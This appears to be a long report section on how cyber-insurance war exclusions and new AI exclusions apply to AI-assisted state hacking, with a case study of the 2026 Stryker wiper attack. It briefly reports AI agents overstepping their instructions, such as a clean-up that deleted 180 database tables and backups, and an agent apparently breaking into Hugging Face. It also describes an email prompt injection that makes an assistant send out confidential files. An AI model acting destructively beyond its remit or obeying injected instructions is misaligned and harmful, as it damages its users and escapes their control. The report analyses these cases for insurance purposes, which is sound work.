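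Governments also reported AI-assisted attacks in November. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reported that Switzerland had confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents. Four succeeded without major disruption, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure, and the Swiss had not identified the attackers. Italy described mass break-ins completed within hours. The British NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

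An attack on European supermarkets in early November does not belong on the list. Hackers raised the temperature in refrigerators at dozens of stores in one night. Sabin (2026), in *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare*, found no clear evidence that AI had played a part, and the experts she cited disagreed over whether to suspect Russia or Iran.

### Whether AI hides the attacker

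Investigators used to treat an attacker's skill as a sign that a state was involved. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* traces this practice back decades, and the NCSC cited technical skill when it blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in 2018. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable guide. In the cases it studied, a lone French-speaking activist, unconnected criminals and a state spy had each attacked many victims on a scale that, a year earlier, would have required a skilled team. If an insurer argued today that an attack's skill pointed to a state, it would face an expert witness who could cite the students in Hunan.

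Hinton (2026), in *AI Lets One Attacker Look Like A Nation-State*, interviewed Jake Bernardes of Gambit Security, who said that AI agents can copy the methods of known groups, so that somebody in a Milwaukee basement could pass for a Russian-sponsored team. Gambit sells tools for recovering from attacks, so it benefits when people fear them. Its research does describe a lone attacker, though not one posing as a state group. One Chinese-speaking operator with little evident skill started 105 attack projects against online retailers in six days and compromised at least 27 companies, at an AI cost of about $25 each.

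Attackers are also hard to identify from their tools. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published three weeks before its report on Vapor Panda, describes a theft of data from South Korean financial institutions by someone who also used ARTEX. The company could not identify the attacker. Language is weak evidence too, since a model will write code comments in Russian for anyone who asks. Attackers also steal the digital keys that companies use to pay for AI services, which makes the activity look like the key owner's. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen keys.

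States can also hide their involvement by using criminal groups or their tactics. TechTarget's *Why cyber insurance won't cover the next generation of attacks* cites a Microsoft report that Chinese state-linked hackers had adopted ransomware tactics to hide their identity, and that Russia had outsourced espionage to criminal groups.

But AI can also leave investigators better evidence than they had before. Malware shows what ran on a victim's machine, while an AI provider's records can show what the attackers asked for, in what order, from which accounts and over how many weeks. Anthropic's records revealed a Russian operator's online handle and what the Hunan students were studying. Agents also write up their work, and CrowdStrike recovered transcripts from a Vapor Panda server that had exposed them. Google's analysts found that fully automated tools give up stealth for speed and leave noisy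 traces.

These records have gaps where an insurer would most want evidence. A provider sees only the misuse of its own models, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out. When attackers run a model on their own computers, nobody else holds its logs, and skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched. Vapor Panda used DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download, and the system Google found ran partly on models the attackers hosted.

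Even complete logs identify the person at the keyboard, not that person's employer. An insurer has no right to see the logs without the provider's consent or a court order, and providers share their findings with governments and other companies, not with insurers. Under the LMA's revised clauses, a provider's published report could count as "objectively reasonable evidence", but a policyholder would ask why a judge should accept a conclusion without seeing the provider's reasons. On the public evidence, an insurer would struggle to prove that a state directed or controlled any of the campaigns described above, although the case is strongest for the Russian one.

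This uncertainty helps a policyholder who can wait for a judgment, because the insurer has the burden of proof, but few can wait. After the attack on the medical company Stryker in March 2026, an Iran-linked group claimed responsibility, but attribution remained unconfirmed. Denny LeCompte, head of the security firm Portnox, told TechTarget that companies make seven-figure decisions at once and learn whether the policy covers them "much later, if at all". A criminal who imitates a state could therefore leave the victim arguing for months over a loss that the policy covers.

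AI will probably make attribution harder for ordinary claims but easier for a few very large ones, because a provider and several governments would investigate an attack that damaged a whole country. No one has yet tested this in a coverage dispute.

### When an agent exceeds its instructions

Both versions of the LMA's test for state backing are awkward to apply to human proxies, who may take a government's money and then pursue their own plans.

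The clauses define a cyber operation as the use of a computer system, so an AI agent that an intelligence officer launches fits the definition. If the agent does more than the officer wanted, the state has still used it, and the clauses do not require the state to have intended the harm.

AI agents sometimes go further than intended. At one of the retailers in Gambit's research, the agents' clean-up deleted 180 database tables, including the backups, where a human thief would more likely have left quietly. If a state's agent did the same on a spying mission, a theft would become a destructive attack. That would not change whether the operation was state-backed, since the revised clauses count both copying and destroying data as cyber operations. But it could push the operation over a threshold that the government had meant to stay below.

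The main difficulty is linking the state to what a contractor's AI agents do. Suppose an intelligence service pays a contractor to spy on foreign ministries, and his agents, running unattended overnight, also break into a hospital supplier and wipe its records. The insurer must show that the state directed or controlled the operation that caused this loss, and proof that the state hired the contractor may not be enough. The contractor's only instruction might be to look for ways into government networks. A judge could hold that a state controls any agents its contractor runs, or that the contractor was acting for himself that night. The older "on behalf of" wording gives the insurer a somewhat better chance because it does not require control.

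In some incidents, nobody directs the attack. Otto mentions an OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026, apparently without aiming at specific targets. An exclusion for state-backed cyberattacks could not apply to this incident, because no state had used the agent. An exclusion for AI itself might apply, and more than sixty insurance groups have filed to adopt one (Phillips 2026, *Viewpoint*).

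### Whether scale can meet the threshold

An insurer that wants to treat a campaign of small thefts as significant impairment must show that the thefts were one operation and then show what that operation did to a particular state. The attackers' use of AI may make the first point easier to show. In the Vapor Panda campaign, a single ARTEX controller directed the activity in at least fourteen countries, which makes it look more like one operation than break-ins by separate teams would.

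The second step is much harder for the insurer, especially when the victims are spread across many countries. Suppose a state's agents steal $2 million from each of 280 companies, spread evenly over fourteen countries. The losses total $560 million, but only $40 million in each country, which is not enough to stop any government from functioning. If every victim has a Type 3 policy, the insurers owe the full $560 million, less deductibles, even if they prove that a state was responsible.

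Very large thefts raise the same problem. North Korean hackers stole $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance in late October 2026, and probably used automation to move the money. A Type 1 clause would exclude such a loss once the insurer had proved who was responsible, but a clause with a threshold probably would not, because no state lost the ability to function.

Britain's experience shows that a state can keep working through many state-linked cyber incidents. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said the agency had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026, and that it believed around 75 per cent were state-linked, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. That is about 150 state-linked incidents in a year.

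The threshold can also be met by harm to a state's security or defence, which spying could in principle cause. AI agents that copied enough files from ministries and arms makers might weaken a country's defence without disabling any computers. But the insurer would have to prove the damage, and a government that knew about it would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

An insurer does not have to show that an operation met the threshold if it was part of a war, so the Russian campaign is the most dangerous of these cases for policyholders. Stealing designs from companies that supply drones to Ukraine is closer to the fighting than NotPetya's damage to Merck was. Even under a Type 3 clause, a maker of drone components in a neutral country could lose its cover for the theft. A hotel Wi-Fi company that the hackers used only to reach their real targets could conceivably lose its cover too.

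AI could make impairment more likely if it let a state disable many essential services before anyone fixed their shared weakness. There are some signs of the necessary speed. Otto reported that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in August 2026, against an average of eight a month in 2025. Sabin cited a China-linked group that gained deep access to a network in as little as fifteen minutes. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned that Britain faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The Swiss cases show that agents can already break into infrastructure operators' systems, but shutting off a country's power or water requires more than breaking in.

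### The chance of a refusal

Under a clause with a threshold, an insurer's chance of being able to refuse a claim is its chance of proving state backing multiplied by the chance that the attack then meets the threshold. Suppose that before AI an insurer could prove state backing in 40 per cent of the claims where it suspected a state, and that 10 per cent of the proven attacks met the threshold. It could refuse 0.4 × 0.1, or 4 per cent, of the suspected claims. If AI makes proof harder and attacks larger, so that both chances become 30 per cent, it could refuse 9 per cent. Under a Type 1 clause, which has no threshold, refusals would fall from 40 to 30 per cent.

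All the figures in the table are invented. They show how the answer depends on the two chances, and are not estimates.

| Assumption | State backing proved | Threshold then met | Refused under a clause with a threshold | Refused under Type 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4% | 40% |
| Harder to attribute, larger attacks | 0.3 | 0.3 | 9% | 30% |
| Harder to attribute, attacks no larger | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3% | 30% |
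| Provider logs make attribution easier, attacks no larger | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6% | 60% |

If proof becomes harder, as in the second and third rows, refusals under a threshold clause rise only if the second probability exceeds about 13 per cent (0.04 divided by 0.3). Attribution is the main concern for a buyer with a Type 1 clause, but the size of attacks matters more under Type 2 or 3.

The second probability is the share of severe attacks among those proved to be a state's, which may differ greatly from the share among all attacks. Suppose ten claims in a hundred come from severe attacks. Governments investigate those closely, so the insurer proves state backing in three-quarters of them but in only a quarter of the other ninety. It proves state backing in 30 claims, of which 7.5 are severe, so it can refuse 7.5 per cent of all claims. Multiplying 0.3 by the overall share of severe attacks, 0.1,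 would give 3 per cent, which is far too low.

The simple formula also leaves out war. If a tenth of the proved attacks were part of a war, they would be excluded whatever their size, and the first two results would rise to 7.6 and 11.1 per cent. Type 3 clauses have the opposite effect, because outside a war they exclude only part of a loss.

Insurers worry instead about severe attacks they cannot exclude. Suppose they face ten attacks that would impair a state and can prove state backing for eight, so they pay for two. If AI lets criminals mount such attacks and blurs the evidence about the rest, insurers might prove state backing for only five and have to pay for the other five. The exclusion would then fail in its main purpose, protecting the market from accumulated losses. The earlier proposal to exclude any cyber catastrophe, whoever caused it, would avoid this problem, but policyholders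 would lose cover for catastrophic attacks by criminals.

### The view that AI only speeds up familiar losses

The NCSC itself provides the best support for the view that little has changed. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quoted the agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The weaknesses it listed included missing authentication and passwords left in published code. The agency added that the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker could not already get. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Sabin that ARTEX is "not magic", though he found it much faster than a person when he tested it.

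The motives also look familiar. KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026) describes Vapor Panda as a group that has spied on governments, think tanks and energy companies since 2021, and that probably adopted AI to gain more access in less time rather than to pursue a new mission. In the Anthropic data that Mishcon de Reya discussed, 67.3 per cent of 832 accounts used AI to write malware, which hackers did before AI, and only 6.5 per cent used it to move through a network they had broken into.

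This view matches the third row of the table, in which attacks stay below the threshold, attribution gets a little harder, and insurers refuse fewer claims than before. The public cases support it so far, since none of the state-linked campaigns disrupted an essential service. But these cases may understate what is possible. Anthropic found no hacking with its most capable models in the period it covered, and Google reported a fully automated attack in November, only two months after saying it knew of none.

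Even if AI only speeds up familiar attacks, it can increase the number of claims an insurer has to consider paying. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a year with suspected state links and refuses 4 per cent, then receives 2,000 and refuses 3 per cent. Refusals rise from 40 to 60, and the claims it has to consider paying rise from 960 to 1,940. The insurer can raise premiums to meet a steady increase, but it is in a worse position if AI agents use one new flaw to attack thousands of its customers in the same few days.

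## Exclusions for AI itself, 2025 to 2026

An insurer that cannot prove a state directed an attack may still be able to prove that the attacker used AI, for instance from an AI agent's transcripts. An exclusion for AI would let the insurer refuse the claim on that ground. American insurers began filing such exclusions in 2025. They wrote them mainly for liability policies, which pay when other people sue the customer, but some of the wording is broad enough to apply to an attack.

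### The wording of the American exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard American policy forms and is owned by the insurance data company Verisk, issued three optional exclusions for generative AI, effective January 2026. They amend commercial general liability insurance, the ordinary policy that protects a business against lawsuits over injury and damage. CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and invasion of privacy, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a notice from the insurance agents' association Big I. The narrower CG 40 48, printed in full in ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), excludes only personal and advertising injury.

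The forms exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI, which they define as a machine-learning model that is trained on data and can create content. Their examples of content include code, so a model that writes malware fits the definition.

W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, went much further in an exclusion for directors' and officers' insurance, professional liability insurance, and liability cover for people who manage pension and benefit plans. *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, a National Law Review article by lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth, reprints the exclusion, which removes cover for claims arising out of the use of AI "by any person or entity". It also lists a customer's failure to spot content that a third party made with AI, inadequate AI training, and statements about the threats that AI poses to the business. Berkley defines AI as any machine-based system that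 infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, which on its face includes a spam filter. The lawyers doubted that the brokers, claims handlers and judges who have to apply this definition would understand it.

Other insurers exclude only the customer's own use of AI. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes wording that excludes claims "in any way involving" the use of generative AI "by the insured". The wording is very broad, as the paper says, but it does not cover an attacker's use of AI.

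Nobody has published how many policies contain any of these clauses. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), Joe Lam, who helped write the Verisk forms, described a high degree of interest but added that new endorsements usually attract it. Phillips's count of the insurance groups that had filed to adopt an AI exclusion does not measure how many policies contain one, because an insurer that files a form may choose not to attach it to a given policy.

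### Whose AI caused the loss

The table shows how the clauses treat the customer's AI and an attacker's AI differently. It covers only lawsuits against the customer, because none of the clauses applies to the customer's own repair bills or lost income.

| Wording | The customer's own AI causes the harm | An attacker uses AI against the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Verisk CG 40 47 | Excluded | Probably excluded, since the form does not specify whose AI |
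| Verisk CG 40 48 | Excluded for personal and advertising injury only | Probably excluded for personal and advertising injury only |
| Berkley | Excluded | Excluded |
| Use of AI "by the insured" | Excluded | Still covered, unless the customer's own AI played a part |

If criminals used AI-written malware to make a factory's boiler explode and the owner of the building next door sued the factory, the factory's liability insurer could argue under CG 40 47 that the damage arose out of generative AI. American courts often read "arising out of" to require only some causal connection, which is looser than the "due to or resulting from" wording in the Pan American hijacking case. The broker Gallagher warned in *What construction companies should know* that the exclusion may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor.

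The factory would answer that criminals blew up the boiler and that their choice of software was incidental. It could also cite the rule that courts read exclusions narrowly, and the New Jersey ruling in which the court refused to give "hostile" its broadest meaning. The insurer has the stronger argument on the wording alone, but a judge might well hesitate to make the factory's cover depend on how the criminals wrote their program.

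Berkley's clause is less ambiguous because it explicitly mentions the use of AI by anyone. If shareholders sued a company's directors for failing to prepare for an AI-enabled attack, a policy with this clause would probably not cover the directors, even if no state was involved in the attack.

The hardest cases combine the two kinds of AI use. An attacker can hide instructions in an email so that the customer's AI assistant sends confidential files to the attacker when it reads the message. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot that an attacker could exploit without the user clicking on anything. An exclusion for AI use "by the insured" could plausibly remove cover for a resulting lawsuit. A cyber policy without any AI exclusion might not pay either, because the customer had authorised the assistant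 to read the files and the insurer could dispute whether there was "unauthorized access".

Deepfakes cause a similar problem under crime insurance. In 2024 fraudsters cloned an executive's face and voice in a video conference to obtain $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. Leung and colleagues write that it is unsettled whether AI-generated content counts as "direct" communication under crime policies. The attacker's use of AI can therefore put cover in doubt even when the policy does not mention AI.

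An insurer that relies on any of these clauses must prove that AI played the part it alleges. That may be difficult where staff use AI tools without approval and leave no record. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the insurer Allianz found AI losses "difficult to quantify or attribute". Most insurers record these losses as cyber or liability claims and have no system to track them separately.

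### What RAND found in insurers' filings

Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, an American research organisation, published *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* on 16 September 2026. They read the policy forms that insurers file with state regulators through SERFF, a shared electronic system. They also examined databases of AI incidents, federal lawsuits and state laws. Hinton (2026) reported in *RAND Read The Filings* that they sorted insurers into those that exclude AI losses, those that cover them and those whose policies do neither. One insurer can be in different groups for different types of policy.

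Insurers that exclude AI risks include Berkley and any that adopt the Verisk forms. Verisk's ISO forms in general appear in more than 80 per cent of American property and casualty policies, but RAND had no data on how many insurers use the AI exclusions. Companies that offer cover for AI risks include Munich Re, which insures companies against the poor performance of AI models, and specialist firms such as Armilla and AIUC.

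The silent group is the largest. RAND classed insurers as silent if it had not found them taking a position. This probably misclassifies some, because Lloyd's syndicates and others outside the state-licensed market generally don't have to file their policy wordings. Its findings are a better guide to American general liability policies than to large cyber programmes, which often include such insurers.

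RAND is concerned that when a policy does not mention AI, the customer can reasonably expect cover but has no assurance of it. The outcome then depends on wording the drafters chose before they had thought about AI, and on how the person suing frames the case. RAND concluded that leaving AI unmentioned keeps cover possible but makes a dispute more likely.

Its other data suggest that these disputes may have little to do with hacking. Of 249 lawsuits over generative AI, 150 concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models. Of 713 public incidents, 599 involved misinformation or deepfakes. Neither set is a good measure of AI-enabled intrusions, since a victim may never learn what tools the intruder used. RAND does include AI's amplification of existing cyberattacks among the ways losses could accumulate and, like the NCSC, treats it as a familiar kind of loss made worse.

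Leung and colleagues seem to contradict RAND because they measured what the specialist market advertises, whereas RAND measured what most insurers have filed. They compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and judged from public materials whether each product covered, excluded or left unclear each threat. Where they found any position, 52.7 per cent were affirmative, 27.5 per cent silent and 19.7 per cent excluded. Of their 26 entries, 14 were products designed to cover AI, and they counted a marketing claim as cover.

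### Silence about AI compared with silent cyber

A directors' or general liability policy that does not mention AI has much the same effect as silent cyber had in property policies before the Lloyd's reform of 2019. The insurer may never have considered the risk or charged for it.

Silence about AI matters much less in a standalone cyber policy, which usually covers an intrusion however the attacker carried it out. The insurer therefore needs an exclusion to avoid paying for a break-in by an AI agent. Insurers also set the premium with intrusions in mind, although they may have expected fewer of them.

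Leung and colleagues draw a related distinction between silent cyber and AI. Silent cyber raised the question of whether a cyber event had caused a loss under some other policy. With AI, an insurer may also have to decide whether the system was the cause of the loss, the tool, the product that failed or just part of the background. In an AI-enabled attack on a company with cyber insurance, the system is nearly always the tool.

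Bill Pieroni, an executive at an insurance software company, told Insurance Insider that the AI problem would be "much more profound than silent cyber" because insurers could isolate cyber risk. AI produces advice, messages and hiring decisions that become part of a company's own conduct. His point is persuasive for liability insurance, but an AI-enabled attack is a distinct event, like the ransomware attacks that insurers moved into separate policies.

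American insurers are also unlikely to resolve the silence as quickly as Lloyd's did. Lloyd's could order its syndicates to choose between covering and excluding the risk, but the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, to which RAND partly addressed its report, writes model rules that each state can adopt or ignore.

Law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) think the worry is overdone. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, they argued that existing liability policies already cover AI liability without mentioning it, and predicted that express AI cover would grow as cyber insurance did. The think tank CSIS took the opposite view in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, which accused insurers of "regulating by withdrawal". Abraham and Sharkey are right about policies that don't mention AI, but their argument weakens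 as more insurers attach Verisk or Berkley exclusions, and nobody yet knows how many have.

### Cyber policies that mention AI

Cyber insurers have mostly moved towards express cover. In September 2026 Beazley introduced a "clarifying endorsement" that expressly addresses AI-related attacks within its cyber policies' existing cover (Insurance Age, *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement*, 2026). It deals with attackers' AI but left questions open about the client's own (Rosanes, *What Beazley's AI cyber endorsement does and doesn't cover*, 2026). Business Quarter's *Beazley expands cyber cover for AI failures* (2026) described separate provisions for two of those risks: allegations that a company's use of AI broke regulations, and income lost when it has to shut an AI system down.

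Beazley's word "clarifying" implies that its policies already covered AI-enabled attacks. An insurer whose policy doesn't mention AI might still argue that insurers state this coverage explicitly when they intend to provide it. Merck's supporters made the same kind of argument about the rewritten war exclusions, and it is no stronger here.

Coalition, a cyber insurer, added an endorsement in March 2024 for AI-related security failures and fraudulent payment instructions, including deepfakes. Its later deepfake endorsement pays for incident response, but recovering transferred money still depends on the wording of the victim's crime cover. AXA XL's 2024 endorsement helps companies that build their own AI, for instance when someone poisons their training data. The insurer CFC is also adding express AI wording to its cyber policies, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability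 as agent risks multiply*.

There is little evidence of cyber policies that restrict cover because the attacker used AI. Leung and colleagues list six sets of exclusions, none specific to cyber insurance. They note that cyber insurers were narrowing their wordings in 2026 but give no example aimed at attackers' use of AI. Snape (2026) reported that the head of cyber at HSB, part of Munich Re, argued for keeping AI-powered attacks within cyber cover because "you can't really separate them" from other attacks.

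Cyber insurers have a commercial reason to agree with him. Suppose, using invented figures, that an insurer receives 1,000 cyber claims a year, attackers used AI in 600 of them, and the insurer can prove it in 300. An exclusion for attackers' AI would let it refuse those 300. If 100 of the 1,000 claims had suspected state links and the insurer could refuse 4 per cent of those under a war exclusion with a threshold, it would refuse four. As more criminals used AI, the insurer could refuse more claims under the AI exclusion, until customers had little reason to buy the policy.

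An endorsement that affirms cover for AI-enabled attacks does not cancel the war exclusion. Beazley's endorsement works within the existing policy, which includes its war exclusion. The LMA's 2021 model clauses also override any conflicting term. A company whose attacker used AI on a state's orders would therefore face the same tests of war and significant impairment with or without the endorsement.

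Under most standalone cyber policies, an attacker's use of AI affects cover mainly through the war exclusion, by changing what the insurer can prove or how much harm the attack does. In liability insurance, the use of AI can be enough to defeat a claim. ISO's general liability changes for January 2026 also included a revised war exclusion, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025). An insurer that attached both the AI exclusion and the war exclusion could refuse to defend a customer against lawsuits over an attack because the attacker had used AI, even if it failed to prove that a state was behind the attack.

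## The Stryker attack and the war with Iran, 2026

Merck's insurers had to argue that NotPetya was part of a war. The United States was openly fighting Iran in March 2026, when hackers wiped thousands of computers at Stryker, an American maker of hospital beds, joint implants and surgical robots. The Justice Department dates the start of that conflict to 28 February. The attack came eleven days later, and within eight more days American officials had tied the group that claimed it to Iran's intelligence ministry.

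### What Stryker confirmed

Stryker announced the attack on 11 March, the day it happened. In *A Message To Our Customers* (2026), the company reported a worldwide disruption to its Microsoft systems and said it saw no sign of ransomware or malware and believed it had contained the incident. Many employees could not work and the company sent them home, according to Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026).

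The attackers probably did not need malware. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported that they abused Microsoft Intune, which companies use to manage employees' devices remotely. An administrator can use Intune to erase a lost laptop, and an intruder with the same access can erase thousands of devices at once.

Kevin Lobo, Stryker's chief executive, told investors on 30 April that the attack had wiped 40,000 laptops (Stryker, *Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). He said the company could not make products for almost three weeks, and that some hospitals had kept its sales staff out for a time. The factories were fully running again in the week of 1 April. Stryker said in its *Customer Updates* (2026) that the attack did not affect its products, and many operations went ahead with implants that hospitals already had in stock.

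Stryker has not published a total cost. In its April *Form 8-K/A* (2026), it told investors that the attack had materially affected its first-quarter results but probably would not materially affect its forecast for the year. Its May quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), allows a rough estimate of part of the loss. Higher manufacturing and supply costs took two percentage points off the gross margin, which is about $120 million on sales of $6.02 billion. Stryker blamed those costs primarily on idle production. If "primarily" means more than half, the idle factories cost it between $60 million and $120 million.

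Organic sales, which exclude the effects of acquisitions, disposals and currency movements, also fell short, growing 2.4 per cent in the quarter against Stryker's full-year forecast of 8 to 9.5 per cent. Based on comparable sales of about $5.7 billion a year earlier, that gap is roughly $320 million to $405 million. The estimate is crude because growth varies between quarters.

An insurer would pay much less than that, because it deducts sales that the policyholder makes up later. Stryker expected to recover most of the lost sales within the year, and its second-quarter sales rose 9.4 per cent (Becker's Spine Review, *Stryker's net sales climb 9.4% to $6.6B*, 2026). The lasting losses would come from idle factories, urgent cases that went to competitors and the cost of restoring the computers.

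### What the attackers claimed, and what the US government alleged

A group calling itself Handala claimed the attack. It said it had wiped more than 200,000 systems and taken 50 terabytes of data, according to *Stryker cyberattack tests insurers' war exclusion boundaries* (Araullo, 2026). Stryker has confirmed neither number. The first would mean about 3.6 systems for each of its 56,000 employees, which seems high even if the group counted phones and servers. The theft is more credible, because The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the group had posted information stolen from the company. The attackers did not ask for a ransom.

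On 19 March the Justice Department announced that it had seized four web domains run by Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security. It said the ministry had used one of them, Handala's site, to claim credit for a destructive attack on an American medical technology company. The department did not name Stryker, but the date and description leave little doubt that it meant Stryker. CP24's *Iran-linked hackers restore website after U.S. seizes domains* (2026) reports that the department also described Handala as one of several public personas of a hacking unit inside the ministry. The group had its site running again a day after the seizure.

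The FBI linked the four domains to each other through shared leak sites, internet addresses in Iran and common methods, which included destructive attacks. This is good evidence of who ran the websites but less direct evidence of who wiped the laptops, since a propaganda unit could claim somebody else's work. The stolen files considerably strengthen the link between the websites and the attack, because whoever posted them had either been inside Stryker's network or been in touch with someone who had.

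The department called the incident a malware attack, although Stryker had said it found no malware. Whether malware was used should not matter to a war exclusion, because the LMA's definition of a cyber operation does not depend on the tool.

Neither Stryker nor the Justice Department has reported that the attackers used AI. Stryker's quarterly report mentions generative AI only as a general risk, and the press accounts describe an attack that misused an ordinary administrative tool.

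### How the newer clauses would apply

No court is known to have ruled on any of the newer clauses by early December 2026, so the analysis below relies on their wording. The clauses are easiest to test on a hypothetical company in the same circumstances as Stryker and with a standalone cyber policy.

Under LMA5567A, a war would be easier to prove for the Stryker attack than it would have been for NotPetya. American and Israeli forces had been striking Iran since February, and in May Stryker was still warning investors about "ongoing combat operations".

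The insurer must then prove that a state carried out the attack, or directed or controlled whoever did. If Handala is a front for the intelligence ministry's own officers, the state carried out the attack itself. If Handala is a group of sympathisers whose website the ministry runs, the insurer must prove that the ministry directed or controlled them, which raises the same difficult questions as attacks by contractors and patriotic volunteers.

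It is harder to say whether the attack was "part of" the war. The insurer's best evidence is Handala's claim that the attack was retaliation for "ongoing cyber assaults against the infrastructure of the Axis of Resistance", Iran's network of allies. The timing also supports the insurer. Stryker also had a $450 million contract with the US Department of Defense, although nobody has shown that the attackers chose it for that reason.

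The policyholder could answer that Handala had cited cyberattacks on Iran's allies, not the bombing of Iran. It could add that the same ministry had claimed thefts from the Albanian government in 2022, when Iran and Albania were not at war, so the attack on Stryker might be part of a campaign that would have continued without the war. Wiping the laptops of a company that makes hospital beds also had no obvious military benefit for Iran. These are reasonable arguments, but a state at war may well attack ordinary companies to weaken its enemy. The insurer has the better case on this point, and a clearly stronger one than Merck's insurers would have had.

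An insurer that had to prove the attack significantly impaired a state would lose. The attack halted one company for three weeks, but government, hospitals and the economy in the United States continued to function. In Britain, it affected some National Health Service orders, and the service set up an interim ordering system.

Under Type 2 and Type 3 clauses, however, the insurer could rely instead on the war test, which applies to attacks of any size. Some of the trade press left this out. Araullo described LMA5567 as applying a threshold of "major detrimental impact" on a state's essential services, without mentioning that it also excludes smaller attacks that are part of a war. A risk manager relying on that description would wrongly conclude that an attack on a single company is always covered.

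Stryker has its main factories in twelve American states, Puerto Rico and nine other countries, including Ireland, Germany and Switzerland. The location exception in Type 3 clauses does not apply in a war, so the insurer could refuse to pay for a wiped laptop in Ireland as well as one in Michigan.

The table uses invented figures to show how much the insurer could refuse to pay if it proved that Iran was responsible. It assumes that the hypothetical company loses $100 million, $70 million from computers in the United States and $30 million from computers in countries outside the war.

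| Clause | Part of the war | Not part of the war |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Type 2 | $100 million | Nothing |
| Type 3 | $100 million | Nothing |
| Type 4 | $70 million | Nothing |
| Chubb's version of Type 5 | Nothing, unless a government cited the attack as a reason for force or a similar response | Nothing, with the same exception |

Location matters here only under Type 4, which Lloyd's no longer allows. The loss would probably still be insured under Chubb's wording, because the United States was bombing Iran before the attack and responded to the attack by seizing websites, which does not trigger the exclusion.

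The old war exclusions, still common outside Lloyd's, would also be a greater risk to Stryker than they were to Merck. Courts had read "war" to require hostilities between governments, and such hostilities were under way in March 2026. The New Jersey appeal court left room for the exclusion where an act was "clearly connected to war", and an insurer could cite Handala's own statement as evidence of that connection. The broad causal wording of NMA464 would further help the insurer.

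The exclusion might also apply to losses suffered by Stryker's customers. Araullo cited Chris Butler of the business continuity firm Databarracks, who said that some customers had disconnected from Stryker's systems as a precaution and gone back to slower manual methods. Suppose a private hospital in Britain lost income because Stryker could not deliver, and its cyber policy covered interruptions at suppliers. Under a Type 3 clause, its insurer could argue that the loss arose from an operation carried out as part of a war, even though Britain was outside the war and nobody had touched the hospital's computers. The hospital would reply that its loss came from a late delivery, and a court might accept that the loss was too remote from the attack.

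### Why a refusal might still fail

Araullo called attribution the central difficulty for Iran-linked attacks on American targets, and wrote on 23 March that the US government had made no formal determination about Stryker. The Justice Department had made its announcement four days earlier, but Araullo's statement is defensible in a narrow sense, because the department alleged, in support of a seizure warrant, that the ministry ran the site used to claim the attack. The White House went further after NotPetya and stated that the Russian military was responsible.

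A warrant also requires only probable cause, a lower standard than an insurer has to meet at trial. The insurer would need evidence of its own, and wiping destroys some of the traces that investigators use. Under the A versions of the LMA clauses, the Justice Department's announcement would count as evidence, but a judge could still find it insufficient.

The original 2021 clauses would give the announcement more weight for computers in the United States, because the primary factor is the view of the government of the country where a computer is located. For the factories abroad, the views of the other nine governments would count most. If those governments had not taken a view, the insurer would presumably offer the American announcement as evidence.

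To refuse the claim, the insurer must prove both that Iran was responsible and that the attack was part of the war. Suppose it has a 70 per cent chance of proving the first and, if it does, a 60 per cent chance of proving the second. Its chance of proving both is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent, so it would probably lose even though it is more likely than not to succeed at each step. A $100 million claim would be worth about $58 million to the policyholder before legal costs.

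That calculation includes a real possibility that the insurer would fail to prove attribution. If a judge accepted Handala's statement and the FBI's evidence as reliable, the first figure would approach 100 per cent and the insurer's overall chance would rise to nearly 60 per cent. The case would then depend on what "part of" a war means. Insurers might well prefer to settle such a claim, as Merck's and Mondelez's did.

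### Stryker's own insurance

The dispute that the trade press expected may never happen, because Stryker apparently had little outside cyber insurance. Stryker's annual report, the *2025 Form 10-K*, lists cybersecurity and data privacy among the losses for which the company insures itself. Stryker handles part of its self-insured risk through a captive, an insurer it owns. If a captive refuses a claim, the money stays in the same group, so neither side has much reason to go to court over a war exclusion.

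The description does not rule out every outside policy. A captive can buy reinsurance, and the reinsurer could invoke a war exclusion against it. Stryker also buys property insurance from other companies, the kind of cover Merck claimed under, but those policies may now exclude cyber losses.

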